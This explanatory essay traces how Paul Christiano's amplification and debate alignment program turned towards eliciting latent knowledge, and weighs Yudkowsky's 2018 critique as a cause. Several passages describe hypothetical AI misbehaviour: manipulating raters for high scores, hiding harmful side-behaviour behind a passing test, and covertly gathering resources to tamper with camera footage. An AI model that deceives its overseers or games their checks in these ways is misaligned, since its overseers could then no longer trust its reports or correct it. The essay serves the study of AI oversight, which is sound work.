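# What redirected the amplification and debate research program: outside critique or internal discovery?

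## What were amplification and debate, and what took their place?

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check for themselves. They belong to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and their colleagues developed both methods, mostly at OpenAI, in a research program that ran from about 2017 to 2021. By the end of 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI, founded a small nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and begun working on a different problem, eliciting latent knowledge. He and his co-authors believed neither method would solve it. The program had critics from early on, some of whom attacked its foundations, but it is not obvious that they caused the change.

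### Work that nobody can grade

Training a system requires a signal of how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or watch a car and judge whether it drives well. But nobody can tell whether an economic policy or the defences of a large computer network are good just by looking at them. One can wait for the results, but for a transit system that takes about ten years per data point.

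The usual shortcut is to train a system on a measurable proxy for what people want, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system trained hard on that proxy may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate people into giving high ratings. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. By that definition, a system that pursues high ratings instead is not intent aligned, even if it is very capable.

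A safe method also had to be competitive, meaning that it should cost little more than the unsafe method it replaces and perform little worse. If the safe method produces much weaker systems, somebody will use the unsafe one instead, and the safe method will not protect anyone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) raised this worry about its own proposal, noting that people are less likely to use debate if it makes systems weaker. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) gave no threshold for how much extra cost is tolerable, but said it really matters whether the aligned version is 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive. The need to be competitive rules out some easy answers, such as never using a system whose reasoning people cannot follow.

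### One round of amplification

Amplification lets a person answer a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to copies of an AI assistant. Distillation then trains a faster model to imitate this team or to give answers the team approves of. Iterated amplification (often called IDA, for "iterated distillation and amplification") repeats both steps, using the model from each round as the assistant in the next.

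Christiano and colleagues used the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. We'll call the person H and the assistant X, and assume that X can already handle narrower questions about transport. The subquestions here come from the paper, and the answers are only for illustration.

1. H takes the question "Which design is better?" and splits it into three: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks does each one carry?
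2. Three copies of X answer, each working alone. Say they reply that the first design serves more people, that the second costs a fifth less, and that the first needs a tunnel that could open years late.
3. H reads the answers and decides for the second design. This takes judgment about values as well as facts, since somebody has to weigh a late tunnel against a less useful network.
4. The original question and H's final answer become one training example. X trains on many such examples until it can answer questions of this kind in one go, without the subquestions.

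Steps 1 to 3 are amplification and step 4 is distillation. X alone can now do, a little less well, what previously took H and three copies of X. So H can ask the improved copies a harder question, such as what the city should build over the next thirty years.

X gained its earlier skill through the same process, learning to compare usefulness in rounds where H split that question into forecasts of ridership, estimates of how often the system would break down, and comparisons of waiting times. At the start, X answered at random and couldn't help H, so it learned only to copy the simple answers H could give unaided. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, which is much easier to learn than the whole task. The standard for a good transit system enters only through how H combines the answers, and no one ever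 writes it down as a score.

The argument for safety is inductive and starts with an assistant that is trying to help. It assumes that a well-meaning person and well-meaning assistants make a well-meaning team, and that training a model on the team's answers makes the model well-meaning too. If both assumptions hold, every later model will also be well-meaning, however capable it becomes. Establishing each assumption is a research problem, and Christiano expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

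If the rounds went on forever and distillation lost nothing, the model would answer as a person would who could consult copies of themselves, who could consult further copies, and so on. Christiano described this ideal in 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In symbols, if Amplify(X) stands for H working with copies of X, then HCH satisfies X = Amplify(X), so a further round would change nothing. The tree of consultations grows quickly. If everyone has a hundred assistants, a million people are at work three levels down. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because each round of training performs only one split and uses what X has already learned in place of everything underneath. HCH is the target, so the plan could fail because HCH itself gives bad answers or because the training produces something other than HCH.

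### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a game in which a human judge gets help from two opposing AI systems, Alice and Bob, instead of from an assistant.

1. Both players see a question, q.
2. Each states an answer, a₀ and a₁. They are free to agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, s₀, s₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing".
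5. The game is zero-sum: one player's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each player to maximise its chance of winning.

A single network can play both debaters and learn by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, it can give its answer without a debate.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the arguments they choose to make, and never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both players always pick their strongest move,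 that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and learn something about which is stronger without being able to judge the moves.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. They supported it with a theorem about idealised judges and a small experiment with images. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a later attempt by an OpenAI team to get correct answers from experts when the evaluator was not an expert.

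The researchers who proposed debate found it while trying to understand amplification better, and they called the two approximately equivalent. Amplification involves proposing subquestions, answering them, and checking and combining the answers. In debate, one player answers, the other questions the answer by attacking whichever part looks weakest, and the judge checks. The two methods differ most in how the questioner learns, since it imitates the subquestions people ask in amplification but tries to win in debate. Training amplification's questioner to expose the answerer's mistakes, or training debaters on statements written by people, would remove most of the difference.

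The difference matters in some cases. If a person choosing among a thousand destinations can only compare two at a time, debate needs two moves, because Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if there is one. Amplification needs a knockout tournament of ten rounds. So debate copes better when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the right one. Even so, Christiano and Irving both thought it likely that either both methods would work or neither would. That is a good reason to treat them as one program, since a serious objection to one usually counts against the other.

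### The bet that both plans share

Both rest on what one can call the decomposition hypothesis, that people can reach the answers to hard questions through steps that a person can check individually. Ought, a research organisation that worked on this, called it "factored cognition". Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks readers to imagine which questions they could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer, and which would stay out of reach if they also had a hundred fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes and a hundred more copies of its own. Ought's example of a question too hard for one sitting is what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. The crux is whether many people who have never studied physics, with fifteen minutes each, could together do the work of a physicist.

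OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) breaks the hypothesis into two assumptions. The first is that a person can split a task into clear, smaller components. For instance, they might split defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do very small pieces of the task, such as telling whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

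Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for optimism. First, the splitting does not have to be efficient, because X still has something to learn from if ten copies of it do ten percent better than one. Second, human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than staff because they have no office politics and don't need to work at the same time.

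The argument from small gains does not show that the method would be competitive, because gains can continue in every round and still shrink (a half, a quarter, an eighth). The total then levels off, possibly well below what an unsafe method would reach. The comparison with organisations is better evidence, although people in organisations spend years learning their trades and pick up a lot that nobody writes down, while Ought's assistants get fifteen minutes. The hypothesis was reasonable in 2018 but unproven. Debate may not need all of it, since *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* offers a case for debate without using HCH as the standard of a good answer.

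### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's own work moved from amplification and debate to the problem of a model that knows something its overseers do not. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the predicted video looks perfect. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the tampering. The problem, known as ELK, is how to train the model to report what it knows rather than what a human viewer would believe. An honest reporter and one that mimics the viewer can give identical answers wherever people can tell what happened, so labels from those cases may not separate them. Christiano and colleagues believed that debate and iterated amplification would leave this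 problem unsolved even if someone overcame every other counterexample to them. They were applying a worst-case standard, which rejects a proposal if anyone can describe a plausible way for it to fail badly, even an unlikely one. A method can fail this test and still work well enough on the systems people will probably build to be worth using.

The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* describes the center's aim as strategies that keep working however far machine learning scales up. The center then had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. Work on debate continued elsewhere. At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new versions of the debate game in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere set out what a safety argument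 based on debate would require.

### The people, and four possible causes

Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory and ran OpenAI's language model alignment team until he left in January 2021. He is now executive director of the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Irving was the first author of the debate paper. Beth Barnes, whom AXRP (2021) interviewed about debate, came to OpenAI from DeepMind and worked on the human side of debate.

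The best-known critics were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose most prominent researcher is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their initial views differed greatly from Christiano's. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he expected AI resembling current systems to be easier to align than MIRI did, and that he saw at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance.

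Four things could have redirected the program, and more than one of them may have:

1. Critics outside it, at MIRI and elsewhere, persuaded its authors that the plan was unsound.
2. The authors acted on problems that they had already named themselves.
3. Their own experiments came out badly.
4. People left OpenAI, and the research changed because the workplace had.

If outside critics redirected the program, that would be a notable success for agenda-level critique, which is criticism of a whole research plan rather than one paper or result. A critic who objects that the 2018 amplification experiments used a hand-written program in place of a human is criticising a result, and the researchers can respond by rerunning the experiment with people. It is a criticism of the agenda to say that no number of people thinking for fifteen minutes each could do the work of a physicist. One more experiment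 would hardly settle that, and if the critic is right, the researchers have to rebuild the plan or drop it.

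## When did the change happen, and how can its causes be told apart?

Christiano came to believe that amplification needed new ingredients, published proposals that supplied some of them, and left a job at OpenAI for theoretical work at a nonprofit. These three changes happened years apart and may have had different causes.

Christiano's change of job is the easiest change to date. He joined OpenAI in 2017, according to TIME, and stayed until January 2021. At the end of 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research and a co-author of the main papers on both amplification and debate, was leaving. On 27 April, Christiano (2021) wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time at the Alignment Research Center. When he changed employers, he also moved from training models to theory. In December 2021 he told Daniel Filan, the host of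 AXRP, that he worked through examples of things a model might learn for which it is hard to separate what the model knows from what it is trying to do. He described amplification and debate as techniques "that I've worked on in the past".

The published proposals changed more gradually. In late October 2018, Christiano (2018) still presented amplification as a current approach in *Iterated Amplification*. In January 2019 he published an essay on universality, which an overseer has if it knows, in the relevant sense, everything that the model it oversees knows. In June 2020 he published an essay on inaccessible information, meaning facts that a model uses but that no one can check directly or reach by breaking a question into parts. A month later he proposed "learning the prior", later called imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the data that people can understand and judge.

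The date of the change in belief is the hardest to establish, because Christiano never published a retraction and most of the evidence comes from his later statements. In the table, "recalled" marks the entries that rest on his memory in 2021.

| Date | Event | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Christiano publishes ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification | Proposals |
| 2016 | A workshop discusses translation as a hard case for amplification | Belief (recalled) |
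| 2016 | He turns from theory towards applied work | Method (recalled) |
| 19 March 2017 | He gives the basic strategy up to a 50% chance | Belief |
| 2017 | He joins OpenAI | Job |
| Mid-2017 | Until about now, he expects that amplification may need few big changes | Belief (recalled) |
| Early 2018 | He thinks that it needs fundamental additions | Belief (recalled) |
| March 2018 | He offers $10,000 for evidence that his approach is doomed | Outside criticism |
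| 16 March 2018 | Yudkowsky writes a critique of amplification | Outside criticism |
| May 2018 | Irving, Christiano and Amodei publish the debate paper | Proposals |
| 19 May 2018 | MIRI publishes Yudkowsky's critique | Outside criticism |
| October 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei publish the amplification paper | Proposals |
| 29 October 2018 | Christiano's collected essays on amplification begin to appear | Proposals |
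| January 2019 | He publishes the essay on universality | Proposals |
| 13 August 2019 | AI Impacts interviews him about his optimism | Belief |
| June 2020 | He publishes the essay on inaccessible information | Proposals |
| July 2020 | He proposes learning the prior | Proposals |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano describe a failure of debate, obfuscated arguments | Experiments |
| December 2020 | OpenAI announces Amodei's departure | Job |
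| January 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI | Job |
| March 2021 | He explains his worst-case method and replies to Rohin Shah | Method, belief |
| 27 April 2021 | He announces the Alignment Research Center | Job |
| 2 December 2021 | AXRP releases its interview with him | Method |
| December 2021 | Christiano, Cotra and Xu publish the report on eliciting latent knowledge | Proposals |

### Christiano's own account

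In March 2021 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter on the field, asked Christiano what had changed to make an old objection to amplification sound like enough of a failure story for him to start work on a different algorithm. People had said early on that amplification would struggle with, for example, translating between two languages with the help of people who knew only one of them. Shah thought the essay on inaccessible information mostly stated this objection more clearly and generally.

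Christiano began by clarifying, for readers who lacked the context, that he had stopped doing theory to help get applied work going and was now going back to it for several reasons. He said his story was "definitely not" that he had gone back because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready.

He also doubted that there had been a moment when the objection became persuasive. He treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and by that standard amplification had always had plausible ways to fail. His optimism perhaps peaked when he was halfway through writing the ALBA essay, and by the time he finished it he basically had a story about how the scheme could fail. He saw no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and having a new one. His later interview with Filan supports this, because his description of his newer approach again included amplification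 and debate, as ways for a person to follow a model's deductions. A person can judge the nth step much more easily if they can see what the model had concluded after n − 1 steps.

Christiano thought the better question was why he had been so hopeful. Until mid-2017 he had found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, though he called this a bit of a simplification. He remembered discussing translation at a workshop, he thought in 2016. At the time he expected that the learning could happen inside amplification, somewhere in the huge implied tree of people consulting people. For example, to learn from a large amount of text, one assistant could summarise the patterns in the first half, another could summarise those in the second, and a person could combine the summaries. Each half could be split further in the same way. He knew that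 keeping the whole process aligned while it learned was still a big problem.

By 2021 he saw another obstacle. The final answer depends on intermediate results, such as those summaries, which are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to reproduce for each question. He also suspected that amplification and debate would fail on very large trees even if a model could memorise them, for reasons that Barnes's work on debate had raised. He wrote that he ought to have seen this from the start, but "there were too many possibly-broken things" for him to examine each one properly. But it was still not "super obvious" to him that the approach couldn't work, and he didn't think anyone had written a very clean argument against it.

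Christiano says his views stopped changing so quickly after 2016 largely because he turned to applied work. He could see why someone might call that turn unreasonable, given how uncertain the theory was. He still spent some time on theory, and by early 2018 he thought amplification needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". He began discussing this at OpenAI, largely with Irving. He thinks Irving was never as worried, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice, while Christiano was asking about the worst case.

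In 2016 and 2017, he said, he didn't know exactly what safety in the worst case required. He had a vague idea of informed oversight (giving an overseer enough understanding of a model's reasons to see whether its action is harmful) but hadn't worked out which parts of it were hard or necessary. He needed "a ton of examples" before he felt confident, and the essay on universality came out of that work. In the more recent writeups, he was largely publishing ideas he already had. Imitative generalization was a significant improvement on the kind of algorithm he had been considering for a while, and he expected more improvements to follow.

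If this is right, Christiano changed his mind before 2020, not in response to something that year. He knew the translation objection by about 2016 and had an answer to it, but over the next two years, while mostly doing other work, he stopped finding that answer convincing.

### Does the record from the time agree?

On 19 March 2017 Christiano put the odds that his basic strategy would eventually work at "perhaps as high as 50%". By "work" he meant training agents that were benign and also as good as the best model-free reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error what earns reward and don't plan with an explicit model of the world. The extra cost also had to be small, and he gave 20% as an example he would be happy with. In that example, safety measures slow ordinary training by 10%. The system also consults its overseer once for every 10,000 times it runs the agent, and each consultation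 costs as much as 1,000 runs, which adds another 10%.

He called the scheme "still extremely incomplete" and expected trouble with agents that plan extensively. He wrote that he had recently prioritized a practical implementation over the conceptual issues, though he did not think those issues were settled. This fits his later account of a hopeful period in which he did mostly applied work. Even then, he gave the strategy no better than even odds of working, and only for one class of systems. In *alba*, a program he wrote to specify exactly how the ALBA scheme would work, Christiano likewise warned of "a number of deal-breaking problems".

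His main worry also seems to have changed at about the time he remembered. In March 2017 his largest technical uncertainty was robustness, meaning whether training could prevent malign behaviour in general, including in situations unlike the training data. In March 2018, *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) announced a contest for criticism and listed obstacles that might defeat his approach. The first was that important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to split up safely, which is much closer to the problem of the summaries. The list may not have been in order of importance, but it shows, without relying on his memory, that he had the newer worry by then.

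Other statements fit less well. When a commenter on the contest brought up creative insight and translation, Christiano answered that he was "just trying to compete with a particular set of AI techniques". He thought that learning from human data raised separate problems, which would have to be solved case by case. He doesn't seem to have decided by then that such cases called for fundamental additions to the plan. In August 2019 AI Impacts summarised him as "relatively optimistic" about iterated amplification. In June 2020 he noted that the essay on inaccessible information "doesn't reflect me becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification". Asked about that note in 2021, he said that the essay dealt with the same kinds of hard cases as the universality essay a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant it more to clarify his views than to change them.

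These statements are consistent with his account if he thought the missing ingredients could be found. In the 2019 interview he also doubted that the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode one could then write down for amplification. His odds for the wider problem stayed fairly high. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021, Christiano was "at like 50-50" on whether someone could develop an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work for aligning powerful systems. The 2017 figure was for one strategy and the 2021 figure for any algorithm, so they don't form a trend. He had also told AI Impacts that his numbers were very made up and that he would give different ones if asked again. Still, nothing in this record suggests he thought the problem was hopeless. He seems to have moved his hope from a particular algorithm to one that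 nobody had found yet.

### Why the dates don't settle it

If Christiano's belief had changed by early 2018, publication dates make the change look two to three years later than it was. The essays on inaccessible information and learning the prior came out nearly two and a half years later, and the essay on his worst-case method about three years later. Both of the program's main papers appeared after he had begun to think that something fundamental was missing. A reader relying only on publications would place the program's high point in 2018 and its change of direction in 2020. Christiano still had a backlog in 2021, when he described "a big gap" between what he had written up and what he would like to write up.

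Eliciting latent knowledge is more recent still. In the interview released in December 2021, Christiano told Filan that he had been focused for three to six months on a particular case, a mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. The original doubts were more than three years older, so the appeal of this new problem can't have caused them.

Correcting for the delay creates a new difficulty, because the best-known outside criticism also arrived in early 2018. Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* on 16 March, and MIRI (2018) published it on 19 May with Christiano's comments and replies. The objections are older than the March text, since Yudkowsky mentioned having sometimes presented them to Christiano before. The contest was open until 20 April. "Early 2018" is too vague to show whether the change came before or after any of these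 events.

The critics may have changed Christiano's mind or confirmed doubts he already had. His doubts may even have prompted some of the criticism, since he was paying for it.

### Four tests and their weaknesses

Timing alone isn't enough to tell the causes apart, so it also helps to ask whether each proposed cause came before the change, whether its content matches what changed, whether the participants credit it, and whether other people who encountered it reacted the same way.

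The order of events is most useful for ruling out causes. The departures announced in late 2020 can't explain a belief that Christiano held in early 2018, although they could explain when he changed jobs. But most of the known dates are for documents, and people usually talk about ideas before writing them down. The date of the belief comes largely from memory. The fact that something preceded the change is also weak evidence that it caused the change. The translation objection was around for about two years beforehand, and for much of that time Christiano thought he had a way to handle it.

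The test of content is whether a cause would have led to this change and not some other one. If a critic had persuaded Christiano that distillation would corrupt a model's goals, we would expect his new work to be about training, but it was mostly about what an overseer can know. The test is limited because a sufficiently general objection fits almost any change, and two people can arrive at the same problem separately. Shah saw the translation objection and inaccessible information as basically the same argument, but the commenter who had raised translation in 2016 wrote in 2021 that the two versions were different enough to leave the connection unclear.

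Participants' testimony matters because they know about conversations that left no record, but it is also the evidence most prone to error. Christiano answered Shah three years after the change he was describing, and by then the requirements for safety felt "super obvious" to him. In the question-and-answer session, he said of his theoretical work as a whole that some steps had been really hard at the time, but basically all of them now felt obvious. Someone in that position will find it hard to remember what first suggested each step.

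Christiano's reply credits his own examples, Barnes's work and conversations at OpenAI, and names no outside critic. Yet in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, he had told a commenter that one of their earlier comments changed his thinking about part of the plan and "forced me to lower my overall goals", though he believed that the scheme as a whole survived in a slightly different form. His not mentioning critics in 2021 is therefore weak evidence that they had no influence. Either statement could also be biased, since a researcher may prefer to remember finding the mistakes alone, and someone running a contest for criticism has reason to be generous to critics. Christiano recognized the general risk, saying that early 2021 had felt like an unusually good time to change his team's management but that this "might have been a rationalization". Where a later memory conflicts with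 something he wrote at the time, the older statement should usually count for more, with some allowance for his trying to interest people in the plan when he wrote it.

Comparing people gets around some of these problems. Irving worked on the same methods at the same company and heard Christiano's worries directly, yet he went on developing debate after leaving. That suggests the worries alone weren't enough to cause the change, and that Christiano's worst-case standard also contributed. But the two men differed in other ways. Irving was first author of the debate paper, so he had more reason to persist with debate. The people involved also discussed these questions with one another, so when two of them reacted alike, one may have persuaded the other.

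## Did the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI change the plan?

Of the outside critics, Yudkowsky seems the most likely to have changed Christiano's mind. He criticized the whole plan in March 2018, about when Christiano's own doubts were growing, and Christiano read the criticism closely enough to answer almost every point.

In the exchange MIRI published that May, Yudkowsky's general complaint was that he could find no single version of the plan that worked. Whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano seemed to answer it in a way that made another one worse. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a straw version of the plan. Christiano replied that these were all "legitimate difficulties" and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with Yudkowsky's account of what he believed.

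### Good people running a machine they don't understand

Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He had once asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like before any training compressed it. Christiano described people who each lived for a single day and passed around one another's phone numbers, none of whom understood the whole computation. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole answers in Chinese. Searle held that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese even if the person didn't, and he saw this as a problem for alignment. If the room orders dinner, the person inside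 can't make it order a dish they like. Similarly, good people who carry out the steps of a computation they can't follow have no way to make its results good.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone use it in a design without the mathematics. He could see only one way for bright workers to invent it, however many there were, if each started out knowing only arithmetic and could get no further than algebra in a day. They would have to operate, step by step, a machine that was itself an advanced AI, and their good intentions wouldn't carry over to that machine.

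Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system of aligned neurons is aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He meant to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that if the workers ended up running a harmful optimizer, "we're back to square one". When a reader accused him of claiming to have achieved this plan, he replied that he was describing what he hoped to achieve. MIRI had also posted the exchange on the forum LessWrong, and in the comments there he listed pressures he was still struggling with, such as ideas that spread among the workers only because they are good at spreading.

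Yudkowsky also attacked Christiano's frequent comparison of amplification to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, its network learns to imitate the results of the search, and the better network then improves the next search. But the rules of Go give AlphaGo an outside standard by determining who won, while amplification has only the opinion that its workers converge on, so it can't do better than they would if they thought forever. Christiano accepted this limit but didn't think it mattered much, since he expected people to converge on good enough answers even if each had only a short time.

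That expectation is a form of the decomposition hypothesis, and Christiano wanted to test it by experiment. In the LessWrong comments he asked one doubter whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The doubter thought they probably could, but was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. Christiano also predicted that people would learn to break tasks like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, and that good demonstrations would arrive within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had, he answered "I think not". He was happy with the progress on some easier physics problems but said it was much slower than he had hoped. He had mostly changed his views about people, institutions and getting things done. Yudkowsky's scepticism therefore held up better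 than Christiano's forecast, although the missed deadline is only weak evidence that such tasks can't be decomposed.

### X and only X

The second objection was that training can't easily check for hidden, harmful behavior. It is fairly easy to train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, because one can run the program and count its moves. But the same program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals, and no test of cube-solving would reveal this. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because it is easy to test that a program does X but not that it does nothing harmful besides X. A careless team can train on the easy test and get ahead while a careful team works on unsolved problems. He thought that difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to a safe project.

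Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation of a human would avoid the problem, since a perfect copy of a trustworthy person has that person's properties and no others. This was the part of Christiano's thinking that excited him. But Christiano didn't believe perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He planned to catch the hidden Y through informed oversight, with a smarter AI as the overseer, and to add techniques for finding the situations in which a system was likely to behave badly, or for showing that there were none. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. If Yudkowsky could convince him that one of them was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

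### How good must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky's third objection was that the safety method needed imitation so exact that only an extremely powerful AI could do it. If he knew for certain that an AI behaved exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller, he would trust it not to hide phone signals in a puzzle program. He would not have that assurance about an AI that merely passed for human in conversation, because it could do any harm that people can't detect. But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. It would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. The builders would therefore have a dangerous, untrusted system before the safety method could start.

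Christiano fully agreed that the plan couldn't depend on perfect imitation. He said his imitations could be poor as long as they did no harmful optimization. They would "mess up all over the place", which might make the system incompetent but not dangerous. If he was right, the dilemma didn't apply to his plan. But his answer made the plan depend even more on informed oversight and reliable training, and he had no working method for either.

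### A million predictors

The last objection was about cost. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested a way to get honest predictions of human behaviour from untrusted AI systems. Developers would train a million different predictors, so that at least one would happen to be honest, and look for cases where the predictors disagreed. They would then ask a real person about those cases and discard the predictors that did badly. As Yudkowsky understood it, this would make the system a million times as expensive.

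Yudkowsky also calculated how many comparisons with real people the scheme would need. Suppose a dishonest predictor shifts one millionth of its probability from honest messages to a harmful one, giving it a one-in-a-million chance of replacing what a person would have written. Each comparison with a real person then multiplies the predictor's odds by 0.999999. After a million comparisons, the odds have fallen to about 1/e, or 37%, of their starting value. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million comparisons, since ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. Each comparison uses a day of somebody's thought, so the total is about 19,000 years of thinking. With a million predictors, some would do well by luck, so Yudkowsky raised the figure to 14 million comparisons, perhaps for every bad predictor.

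Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". But the plan didn't depend on the ensemble, which he had offered as one of three possible approaches when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. He guessed that some tricky mathematics could reduce the comparisons to a small fixed number for each bad predictor. Even so, he had become pessimistic about large ensembles, partly because he thought a million predictors wouldn't be enough, and now preferred methods based on verification and on making a model's reasoning transparent. Both men had come to think that ensembles would fail, for reasons that only partly overlapped.

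Yudkowsky concluded that the plan was fundamentally not a way to get a powerful aligned AI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. But he wrote that he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align such a system either, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use. Christiano thought that most of these difficulties would also afflict MIRI's own work on the foundations of rational agency, which seemed to him a way of procrastinating on them. Neither man was asking the other's funders to stop, and the critique gave Christiano no alternative he found more promising.

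### Which objections came back?

If this exchange redirected Christiano, his later reasons should resemble Yudkowsky's objections. The closest match is the X-and-only-X objection. In *My research methodology*, Christiano described an AI that searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to human raters. It finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to fake the camera footage. People can check X, the attractive video, but not Y, the seizure of the cameras. The example of the diamond and the tampered camera in the report on eliciting latent knowledge has the same structure.

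Christiano didn't necessarily get the idea from Yudkowsky. His answer to X-and-only-X was informed oversight, which he had thought of before the critique. *Prize for probable problems*, his call for criticism from the same month as the critique, listed two of the ways his approach could fail: informed oversight might be impossible, and amplification might make harmful optimization worse. He later worked out which parts of informed oversight were hard and why. Yudkowsky's critique, which concentrated on imitation, contains little about this.

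Yudkowsky's argument about aligned parts partly matches the later change. He wrote that an agent's alignment applies to the things the agent understands, which is close to the idea behind universality, that an overseer should know whatever the overseen model knows. But his example, Hessian-free optimization, fits the change badly because it is mathematics. Christiano maintained in the LessWrong comments that anything people can formalize can be distributed among many short-lived workers, with formal steps replacing intuition. The cases that later troubled him most were things a model learns from a great deal of data, such as a language. In the same comments, he discussed abilities that a person has acquired by practice and can use only by running the trained brain on familiar inputs. He credited Wei Dai, another of his critics, rather than Yudkowsky, thanking him for "this tight impossibility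 argument". That argument is much closer to Christiano's later reasons than anything in the Hessian example.

Christiano did not include the dilemma about imitation or the compute that ensembles require among the reasons he gave Rohin Shah in 2021. If these two objections had changed the plan, he would probably have moved towards more faithful imitation or ways to filter predictors with less compute, but he did neither.

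Yudkowsky's general complaint may have had more effect than his specific objections. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete setup with every variable fixed at once, and Christiano's later method is to make an algorithm steadily more precise until he can tell a story about how it fails. One commenter on *My research methodology* saw shades of the "security mindset" that MIRI recommends. But Christiano had trained as a theorist, and he compared his method to how computer scientists look for a hard case that breaks an algorithm, and to how early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had formal definitions of security. He could easily have come to work this way without Yudkowsky.

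### What the private talks could have done

Yudkowsky and Christiano had talked at length at least twice before the critique. According to the text MIRI published, by the time of his replies Christiano had grown pessimistic about ensembles since discussing them privately with Yudkowsky, and his thinking about reliable training had become "much sharper". Being pressed about ensembles may well have helped. But ensembles were a tool for making training reliable, and dropping them doesn't explain why he came to doubt that an overseer could know enough.

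More suggestive evidence comes from the comments on MIRI's posting, where Christiano recalled that Yudkowsky had once used calculus as an example of knowledge that can't be split up. Christiano repeated his answer about formal representations and noted that it leads to a further problem. If people manipulate a theory purely formally, how can they tell that it is only making predictions and isn't itself an optimizer doing something harmful? That question, about what is going on inside a useful model that nobody understands, is very close to what he was working on in 2021. The conversation with Yudkowsky seems to have been one of the places where he encountered this question, though he doesn't say it was the first.

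The objections may have influenced Christiano more than he acknowledged. In 2021, looking back on ten years of progress in his own thinking, he described much of it as "rediscovering things that other people already knew". He could have rejected an objection, reached it again years later through his own examples, and sincerely remembered it as his own, and the public record can't rule this out.

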